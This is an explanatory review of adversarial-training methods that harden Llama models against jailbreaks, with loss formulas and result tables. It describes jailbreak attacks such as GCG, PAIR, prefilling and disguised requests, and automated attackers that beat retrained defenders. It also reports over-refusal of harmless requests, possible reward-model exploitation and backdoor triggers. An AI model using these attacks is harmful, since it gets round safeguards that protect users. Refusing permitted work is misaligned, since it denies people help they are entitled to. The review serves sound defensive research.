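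R2D2 saved time by reusing its attacks. It kept a pool of 180, and in each round it improved eight of them with five more GCG steps against the current model, then updated the model. Every 50 rounds it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The update combined three losses: a "toward" loss that raised the probability of a fixed refusal, an "away" loss that lowered the probability of the harmful answer, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations.

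Training for 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s. The starting model was Mistral 7B, not Llama. GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

The model had also learned to refuse harmless requests because they were phrased as commands. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues gave it 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in HarmBench are, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely.

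### Continuous adversarial training and its preference variant

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through text with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which attacks the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first turns its tokens. Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." CAT adds a vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and adjusts these vectors, together called $\delta$, to make the harmful answer more likely:

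$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $x+\delta$ stands for the altered embeddings. The vector for each token has to stay within a length $\epsilon$. For Llama 2, the limit was 0.05, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. After ten steps, CAT holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model to lower

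$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where $(x_u,y_u)$ is an ordinary prompt and answer, with no attack. The first two terms are the toward and away losses again. The away term has no lower limit, so training can always gain by making the harmful answer even less likely. In early experiments this term took over and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut off both adversarial losses at a threshold and used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

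CAT's ten attack steps need 20 passes through the model, ten forward and ten backward, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 uses about 700 times as much compute as CAT over a whole training run. They assumed 2,000 rounds of R2D2, but *HarmBench* reports 500, which would lower the ratio to about 180.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAT reduced GCG's success rate on 40 HarmBench requests from 42.5% to 5%, or from 17 requests to two. The other two attacks were PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Before the training, one of them succeeded on 10% of the requests and the other on none, though the paper's chart and table differ on which. After it, neither succeeded on any. The model answered 95% of the harmless commands, down from 97.5%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from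 43.2% to 43.0%.

The second method in the paper, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), joins the same attack to preference training. It treats the safe answer as the preferred one and the harmful answer as the rejected one, and uses the squared loss from IPO. Let

$$d_\delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

compare the model under attack with the frozen reference model, which is not under attack. The loss is then

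$$\Big(d_\delta(y)-d_\delta(\hat y)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for the gap between the two shifts is 2. To reach it, the model under attack must favour the safe answer over the harmful one about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as strongly as the reference model does in normal conditions. Without an attack, an untrained model has a gap of 0 and a loss of 4. An attack that pushes the gap to −3 raises the loss to 25. The loss also rises as the gap widens beyond 2, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling. CAPO therefore puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything, and Xhonneux and colleagues used it without any ordinary conversations in the training data.

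Xhonneux and colleagues did not report CAPO results for Llama. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, CAPO cut PAIR's success rate from 40% to zero, while CAT left it at 40%. The CAPO model also answered 90% of the harmless commands, compared with 65% for the CAT model. On Google's Gemma 2B, CAPO did slightly better than CAT against PAIR but worse against GCG. When they trained with the preference loss on the same answers but without the attack, GCG's success rate on either model changed by only one request in 40, so the robustness came from including the attack in training.

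### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used latent adversarial training (LAT), which moves the attack deeper into the model by perturbing the residual stream. This stream is a running list of numbers for each token that every layer of a Llama model reads and adds to. The hope is that later layers represent ideas more abstractly than embeddings do, so that one perturbation can stand in for many different wordings.

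Let $f$ be the part of the model before the perturbation and $g$ the part after it. For a prompt $x$ with a harmful answer $r$ and a refusal $c$, the attack looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log P\big(r\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(c\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon.$$

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with $r$ and $c$ swapped, while the perturbation stays in place. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations only at the prompt positions, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and combined this with an attack on the embeddings.

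The size limit applies to each layer separately, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose it by trying several values. A later implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), set the limit at a length of 6 and ran 16 attack steps per round. Some limit is necessary, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no limit broke both their trained models and the originals.

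LAT's away loss, $-\log(1-P)$, flattens as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so it should not diverge as CAT's can. This form worked for the LAT team, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it in CAT, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

A third term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour and is always computed without an attack. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on answers from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. For Llama 3, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the model's predictions on those conversations close to the original model's. They found that the second approach better preserved a capable model's abilities, perhaps because it doesn't teach the model to imitate answers worse than its own.

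The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent. The middle column shows a control model trained on the same refusals and harmful answers, but without any attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older token-level search, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

| Test | Original | Refusal training only | With LAT |
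|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, ASR | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, ASR | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG, ASR | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Benign compliance | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the reduction in attack success rate on most attacks. The exception was PAIR, where refusal training made the model more vulnerable and LAT was needed to bring the rate below the original. These rates come from the StrongREJECT grader, which gave PAIR an 8.9% success rate against the original model, while HarmBench's classifier gave 54.0%.

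Sheshadri and colleagues also applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat. It cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 0.7% and PAIR's from 17.7% to 6.5%. Training against embedding attacks alone cut the rates to 1.9% and 3.0%. Adding latent attacks to the training gave the best average robustness, and the model still complied with 96.2% of benign requests, compared with 97.6% before training. LAT needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which are the better measure of the practical saving.

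LAT can also use a preference loss. The attack perturbs the model's activations to minimise the DPO loss with the labels flipped, which pushes the model to prefer the harmful answer. The model then trains on the correct labels under that perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues used this version to remove backdoors (hidden trigger phrases that a model has been trained to obey). On one of five backdoored models, the average safety reward with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after plain DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent attacks. They didn't test the DPO version against jailbreaks, so neither paper shows how well a preference loss combined with latent attacks protects Llama from them.

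Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the model's activations without using attacks in training. Training penalises the new model when its activations on a harmful answer are similar to the original model's. A second loss penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text. The idea is that a model has to pass through similar internal states to write a harmful answer, however the attacker worded the prompt. If those states no longer lead to coherent harmful text, developers don't need to find the attacker's wording first.

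### The 2026 retests

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, retested both methods on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared them with their own method of the same name (LPA). LPA keeps the attack from LAT but replaces the harmful requests with 66 short statements about personality, mostly from a public collection of psychological test items. The model should agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and disagree with the other 21, which describe traits such as malice. The attack perturbs the activations to push the model toward the wrong reply, and training teaches it to give the right one anyway. Training takes five to ten minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for LAT and five to 11 hours for CAT.

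The next table gives selected results. "Clean" is accuracy on harmless requests, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench is a score for answers in conversation, here from 0 to 100. All other figures are percentages.

| Model | GCG, ASR | PAIR, ASR | TAP, ASR | Clean | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 40 | 15 | 21 | 78 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 63.2 |
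| Llama 2, LAT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 16 | 37 | 34 | 67 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2, LPA | 34 | 11 | 20 | 79 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3, original | 27 | 25 | 26 | 99 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0 | 2 | 6 | 92 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 1 | 26 | 19 | 92 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3, LPA | 0 | 3 | 6 | 99 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

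LAT made Llama 2 almost immune to these attacks but left it of little use. Clean accuracy fell from 78% to 13%, and the GSM8K score fell by about two thirds. MMLU fell by less than three points, so checking only that score would have missed the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues had already warned that MMLU tests usually leave out chat formatting, and that a model can refuse nearly everything in chat while still scoring well on MMLU.

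This collapse is hard to reconcile with the original paper's results, where the LAT version of Llama 2 complied with 96.2% of benign requests and scored 58.6 on MT-Bench. Le and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time or used different system prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues had themselves warned that LAT is difficult to tune. The retest is good evidence that LAT can ruin a Llama model, but not that it always does. The two papers agree much better on Llama 3, though the original did not include GSM8K, where the model's score fell 30 points after LAT in the retest.

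CAT did worse in two retests than in the original paper, where it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from about 40% to 5%. Starting from about the same rate, Le and colleagues measured a drop to 16%, and Fu and Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured a drop to 23.6%. PAIR's success rate more than doubled after CAT in one retest and roughly halved in the other. Fu and Wang used looser cut-offs to preserve usefulness, which probably explains some of the gap between their results and the original ones. The original figures are also based on only 40 requests.

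A third retest suggests that LAT's protection on Llama 3 is uneven. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, scored answers with StrongREJECT's grader and reported the average score instead of an ASR. LAT cut the score for GCG from 29.8 to 4.5, but the score for an attack that disguises requests as code fell only from 22.3 to 19.2. Refusals of harmless prompts in OR-Bench rose from 10% to 38%.

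Chen and colleagues blame the attack's fixed target. It always pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer, so the model practises resisting one kind of failure. Their alternative has no target. It learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ to add at an early layer, and measures the average change $c_k$ that each one causes at a later layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which satisfies

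$$\lVert C\rVert_* \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert c_k\rVert_2,$$

with equality only when the changes are all at right angles to one another. A large norm therefore requires changes that are both strong and different. On Llama 3, this version cut the score for the code-based attack to 8.3 and refused 20% of the OR-Bench prompts. Its training data included other prompts from OR-Bench, which may account for some of the lower refusal rate. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most varied directions worked as well as all 512, which supports the view that variety matters more than number.

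### How far does training on personality go?

LPA made Llama 3 nearly as robust as LAT did and kept most of the model's mathematical ability. Le and colleagues report that LPA reduced utility by at most 0.9%, but their table shows Llama 3's MT-Bench score falling by almost 8%. LPA did little on Llama 2, where a more aggressive version cut GCG's success rate to 16% but also lowered clean accuracy to 60%.

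Le and colleagues argue that personality statements help because a model with a stable, agreeable character also avoids harm in situations the training didn't cover. As a check, they reversed the answers to train the model to endorse the bad traits and reject the good ones. TAP's success rate on Llama 3 then rose to 38%, above the original model's 26%, so the content of the statements matters, not only the perturbation.

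But LPA may also make a model more likely to refuse requests in general. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, the LPA model refused 97.3% of prompts and the LAT model refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues present the lower rate as an advantage for LPA, but both models refused almost every prompt.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, offers a fairer comparison. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues stopped each method at its most robust point before usefulness measurably declined, and ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly against the trained models. On Llama 3 8B, LPA again lowered the success of all six types of attack, though LAT did slightly better on some. They had tuned LPA's settings on Qwen3-8B and reused them unchanged. On Qwen, LPA refused 66% of the hard OR-Bench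 prompts, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for a LAT version of similar robustness. LPA can evidently work without refusing nearly every borderline prompt, but this result is not from a Llama model.

### Why would perturbing embeddings stop written attacks?

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. The p-value they report corresponds to a sample of only four models, so the result is not conclusive.

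Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation in a much simpler setting. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear rule, followed by a question, and the model must infer the rule to answer it. The model has an embedding matrix $W$ and a single layer of linear attention. Training perturbs the embeddings of all the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$, in imitation of a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a request. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

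$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, which describe how much $W$ stretches its input in different directions. If they stay fixed, a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound. This is because, in the formula for the trained model, the perturbations have the same effect as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that shrinks a model's coefficients. The model responds less strongly to every example, including those the attacker changed.

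The setting leaves out much of what makes jailbreaks difficult. The attacker makes small numerical changes and can't swap words or reword the whole request. The setting has no refusals, and its model is simpler than a real Llama model, which has dozens of layers of non-linear attention. The proof also covers a simplified training loss, and the singular values may change with $\epsilon$. Most importantly, the constant term can hide a loss of usefulness. A model that ignored its examples and always answered zero would satisfy the bound for any attack, much as a chat model can become robust by refusing everything.

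Because their theoretical bound implies that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. On Llama 2, this lowered PAIR's success rate from 13.4% with plain CAT to 4.6%. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, compared with 68% for plain CAT. On an 8B model from the Llama 3 series, robustness was similar to plain CAT's, but the preference rate fell from 46% with plain CAT to 30% with the penalty. The original model's rate was 86%.

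These results only weakly support the theory. The new method also put a fifth as much weight on the adversarial loss as plain CAT did, so the penalty may not have caused the differences. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on two other models, robustness and usefulness showed no consistent trend.

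## What did alternating rounds of attack and retraining achieve?

Attacks on a model's activations take little computing, but nobody can type them as prompts. An older approach keeps the attacks as text and works in rounds. Developers collect or generate prompts that defeat the current model, label its answers, retrain it on the labelled examples and then attack the new version. People can write the prompts, judge the answers, or write the safe replies that the model learns from. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers passed most of this work to other models, and the cost of retraining a small Llama model on jailbreaks fell to a few dollars. The rounds nearly always stopped the attacks that had supplied the training data, but they worked less well against an attacker that had also been through another round.

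### Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta's red team of more than 350 people, including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, wrote the attacks. They tried to draw harmful answers from the model and rated the risk in each conversation on a five-point scale. Meta used the conversations to fine-tune the model and train its feedback models, then gave the red team the next version. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the exercises produced 14 batches of prompts over several months.

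Meta measured progress by counting how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating answer. For the 7B model, this figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a red-teamer needed to find a successful prompt rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. The test was adaptive because people wrote new prompts against each version. But the figure also depends on the attackers' skill and patience, and it would fall if they ran out of ideas.

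Meta also retried prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and on average 90% of them failed against a new candidate model. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because Meta used data from those exercises in training.

Retraining in rounds can damage a model's existing skills. One version, trained only on answers sampled from its predecessor, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely solved the problem.

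Most of these rounds used rejection sampling, which is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense because the reward only decides which answers enter the training set, and the model learns nothing from the rest. With PPO, which Meta added late in the process, the model also learns from its low-scoring answers. The later projects described below trained on selected answers or used DPO, so they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning itself adds.

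### MART: a second model writes the attacks

Ge and colleagues automated red-teaming. They fine-tuned the 65B version of the original LLaMA, a base model rather than a chat model, on two public instruction sets, then used one copy as the attacker and another as the defender. People wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, some of which were kept for testing. After that, the feedback came from Llama 2's safety and helpfulness reward models, which had been trained on human comparisons.

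In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the defender answered them. If an answer's safety score was low enough, the prompt counted as a success, and the attacker was trained to produce it from the earlier prompt. Answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness were added to the defender's fine-tuning data. The helpfulness threshold kept out many bare refusals, including one that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

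The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew an answer the safety reward model classified as violating. SafeEval contains human-written prompts similar to the seeds, and Anthropic Harmless is a public set from another source.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
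| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

In every round, the attacker's new prompts succeeded at least about twice as often as the fixed SafeEval prompts. Their success rate rose slightly in the second round, even though the model's results on both fixed tests improved. It then fell to about 10%, and Ge and colleagues stopped because the few successful prompts provided too little new training data. They suspected that further progress would need outside help, such as human red-teamers or other kinds of jailbreak. The low final rate may therefore partly reflect the attacker running out of variations.

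Ge and colleagues used the same reward model to select the training data and score the tests, so they also asked people to judge the answers. On SafeEval, the human-judged violation rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a 54% reduction, while the rate measured by the reward model fell by 85%. The reward model flagged more answers than people did before training, and fewer afterwards. This could mean that the defender had learned to exploit the reward model, or that the reward model misses the subtler violations that safer models produce. The reward model also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than people did, although ChatGPT had not been trained against it, which supports the second explanation.

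The defender's helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds. Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model was still safer, with a human-judged violation rate of 4.2% on SafeEval. *MTSA* (2025) later extended round-by-round red-teaming to longer conversations and used MART as a baseline.

### SEAS: learning from the unsafe answer too

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced fine-tuning on selected answers with DPO. They started both the attacker and the defender from the Llama 3 8B base model. They trained the attacker on 16,000 adversarial prompts, and the defender on about 101,000 ordinary instructions with no extra safety training.

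Each round began with 5,000 seeds. The attacker wrote five prompts from each seed, the defender wrote five answers to each prompt, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled the resulting 125,000 answers. In the defender's training pairs, a safe answer was preferred over an unsafe answer to the same prompt. In the attacker's pairs, a prompt that had worked was preferred over one that had failed. The DPO reference model was always the previous round's version. Diao and colleagues trained the defender on about 2,000 safety pairs per round, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 pairs of general data to preserve its usefulness.

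Over three rounds, the attack success rate on the SEAS test set fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, then 11.0%, then 7.0%. On two public test sets it fell from 24.9% to 5.1% and from 20.4% to 2.5%. False refusals on XSTest stayed about level. The defender also did better on a general test of answer quality, but a model trained on the general data alone improved just as much. That model was no safer, so the safety pairs caused the fall in successful attacks.

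Two further experiments help explain this result. When Diao and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the attack success rate was 67.9% after one round and 32.9% after two, far worse than with DPO. They attribute the difference to the unsafe answers, which DPO makes less likely and fine-tuning does not use. In the other experiment, they trained the starting model once on the pooled data from all three rounds, and its attack success rate was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the model trained in rounds. This suggests that training in rounds works better, but not necessarily because the attacks were newer, since both models trained on the same attacks. The pooled run also kept the unsafe starting model as its reference model throughout, and many of the answers it trained on came from later versions of the defender.

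Even after three rounds, the SEAS model did not match Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's safety-trained model, which scored 5.5% on the same test. Meta's model also refused many of the harmless prompts that Diao and colleagues wrote to resemble attacks.

### One round of DPO on collected jailbreaks

A developer who starts from Meta's chat model may not need several rounds, or an attacker model. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single pass of DPO could improve the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two Qwen models.

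To build the Egida dataset, researchers gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They then disguised the requests in 20 jailbreak styles, for a total of 61,830 prompts. Each model answered the training prompts, and each unsafe answer became the rejected half of a DPO pair. The preferred half came from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small, which had answered the undisguised request under an instruction to be as harmless as possible. Llama Guard 3 screened these safe answers, and the researchers reviewed them. Each model trained on between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

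Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that even their largest main training runs would cost about $3 for an 8B model and $20 for the larger ones at cloud prices. The group's model cards give exact scores for the HPAI-BSC versions of the 8B and 70B models. ALERT and DELPHI are other safety test sets. The last row measures how many words a free-text answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. All other figures are percentages.

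| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida test set, ASR | 34.7 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| ALERT, basic requests in disguise, ASR | 44.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 | 0.6 |
| DELPHI, ASR | 16.0 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 0.7 |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts refused | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 34.7 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset refused | 32.4 | 31.9 | 2.2 | 35.1 |
| General exams, average score | 45.3 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 57.7 |
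| MMLU in free text, word overlap | 64.6 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 3.8 |

The Egida test set contains only topics and attack styles that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues left out of training. The topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. The nine styles included DAN and others chosen because they had been especially effective. After training, the most successful style still worked about 5% of the time. Results differed more between styles than between topics, and the hardest styles varied by model. Training on more examples helped more than training on a wider range of styles or topics.

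This is good evidence that DPO does more than teach a model to recognise the training prompts. However, one of the held-out styles came from the same attack method as two of the training styles, so the two sets were not completely separate. All nine styles were also fixed before the training began, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not search for new attacks on the retrained models.

The 8B model's gain came with almost no measured side effects. The 70B model became the safest of the four but refused about a third of harmless prompts, and its free-text answers to exam questions no longer resembled the correct ones. Its general exam scores barely reflected this damage, as with Llama 2 after LAT. The 70B run used a learning rate ten times that of the 8B run, so size may not be the cause. The large Qwen model, which trained with the same settings, did not start refusing more. With 50,000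 examples, the 8B model also refused up to 35% of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones.

Llama Guard 3 scored the attacks. On 1,000 answers from ten models, it agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with one another. That level of agreement is enough to detect a fall from 35% to 4%, but the exact value of a figure as small as 4% is uncertain.

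### Does each round fix only yesterday's attacks?

Liu and colleagues object that in alternating rounds, attackers overfit to weaknesses that the next defender no longer has, while defenders keep falling behind new attacks. One can check this by retraining a model and then running the attacker against it again.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, retrained it, and attacked it again. Their attacker keeps a grid of prompts, sorted by type of harm and style of attack, and replaces a prompt whenever it finds a more effective variation. They fine-tuned the model on refusals of 1,200 such prompts. On 300 held-out prompts from the same attacker, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the attacker again from the start against the retrained model, the rate reached 39%. The held-out prompts therefore overstated the gain in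 robustness, but even the new attack succeeded less than half as often as the original one.

Diao and colleagues ran a more detailed test, in which every version of their attacker faced every version of their defender. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| | Starting defender | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
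| Attacker 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

Each retraining made the defender more robust to the attacker that had supplied the data. For example, attacker 1's success rate fell from 59.0% against defender 1 to 14.6% against defender 2. But updating the attacker once cancelled all of the gain in the first and third rounds and most of it in the second. Attacker 3 succeeded in 74.0% of attempts against defender 3, although it had never trained against that defender. After three rounds, the defender was more vulnerable to the current attacker than it had been at the start.

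These rates may be somewhat inflated because Llama Guard 2 both selected the attacker's training data and scored the attacks. The attacker could have learned to provoke answers that the classifier wrongly flags as unsafe. The 74.0% rate was also measured against a model with little safety training. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, attacker 3 succeeded 17.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the starting attacker.

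In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), retraining held up better against the next attacker. The defender was a circuit-breaker model, apparently a version of Llama 3 8B judging by its exam scores, and a 32B reasoning model wrote the attacks. With eight tries per request, the attacker succeeded on 73% of requests before the defender's first retraining and 4% after it. Another round of attacker training raised this only to 9%, and a second retraining lowered it to 7%. To avoid the kind of forgetting that Meta had seen, Wang and colleagues restarted from the original defender each time and trained it on the successful attacks they had collected. The model's average score on general tests held steady, but its score on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

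The defender did much worse against an attack from outside the training loop. By the strictest scoring, that attack succeeded on all requests before training, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The loop's own attacker already rarely succeeded after the first round, so a low success rate for that attacker is poor evidence of general robustness, even when it has adapted to the defender.

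The reasons for training in rounds are mainly practical. Wang and colleagues chose ordinary refusal training for its "simplicity and stability", and a single update of the 8B model cost only $3. Each round also leaves a fixed set of prompts, labels and model weights that other people can inspect. Diao and colleagues kept every attacker and defender, so they could test all the pairings.

However, the low prices exclude much of the work. In the experiments of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 270 training runs took about 45 hours in total, while the safety tests took 1,029 hours. Diao and colleagues generated 125,000 answers in each round to obtain the 2,000 safety pairs they used for the defender. Training is also not always stable, as the damage to the 70B Llama model shows.

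The repeated attacks support the first half of the objection, that a defender that stops the last attacker may still fail against the next. They don't establish that training both models simultaneously, as Paulus and colleagues propose, would solve the problem, because none of the experiments with rounds included a simultaneously trained defender for comparison. Simultaneous training also has to stop before a model is released, and anyone who downloads the weights can then train a new attacker against a defender that no longer changes.

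## What happens when one Llama model plays both attacker and defender?

In self-play, a single model writes the attacks and also answers them. Each training step updates both skills, so the defender always faces attacks from the current version of itself, whereas in the experiments with alternating rounds only one side trained at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best-documented version of this method cut the success of four fixed sets of jailbreaks by 44% to 68%, and the model still answered most harmless requests. A second team trained Llama with the same method and got a similar result on HarmBench, but its model refused far more harmless prompts. That team may have started from a different version of Llama.

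### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues used 26,000 plain prompts from WildJailbreak as seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Half of each group goes to the defender unchanged, and the model, acting as the attacker, rewrites the rest. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. The attacker tries to disguise the harmful request without changing its aim, and to make the harmless request look suspicious while keeping it innocent.

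In both roles, the model reasons before it writes and marks off this reasoning from its final text. Only the final text goes to the other role and to the judge, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan. In runs without any supervised data, Llama answered 85% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts with the hidden reasoning and 53% without it.

The judge, WildGuard, then gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful ($q$), whether the defender's answer is harmful ($h$), and whether the answer is a refusal ($f$). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the defender's reward from the game is

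$$G=(1-2h)\,r_{\text{harm}}+\big(1-2\,|q-f|\big)\,r_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The first term is positive for a safe answer and negative for a harmful one. The second is positive when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative when it does the opposite. The attacker receives $-G$. Each role also gains or loses $r_{\text{format}}$ depending on whether it kept its reasoning separate from its final text. The attacker gains $r_{\text{revision}}$ if WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same category (harmful or harmless) as the seed, and loses that amount otherwise.

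The table shows some outcomes with all four reward sizes set to 1. In each one, both roles used the right format and the rewrite stayed in the seed's category.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | $G$ | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | 3 | 0 |
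| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the defender refuses the disguised request to delete government files, it gets a reward of 3. If it writes the program, it gets −1 and the attacker gets 4. In the harmless round, the defender gets 3 for helping to read the public files and 1 for refusing. A defender that refused everything would average 2, while one that always judged correctly would average 3.

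As the second row shows, Self-RedTeam favors a refusal over a safe answer that redirects the user, whereas AdvGame rewards the redirection.

As a side effect, the revision reward favours attacks that WildGuard can still recognise as harmful. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, and the defender gives a harmful answer. The jailbreak has succeeded, but the attacker loses the revision point, and the defender gets credit for not refusing a "harmless" prompt. With equal rewards, $G$ is 0 and the attacker's total is also 0, no better than if the defender had refused an obvious attack. The revision check also compares only the two categories, so the attacker can switch to a different harmful request without penalty.

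### Learning from opposite rewards

Liu and colleagues trained the model with REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no value model. It needs only one answer per prompt, because it compares each answer with the rest of the batch. For role $P$ and the token at position $t$, the raw advantage is

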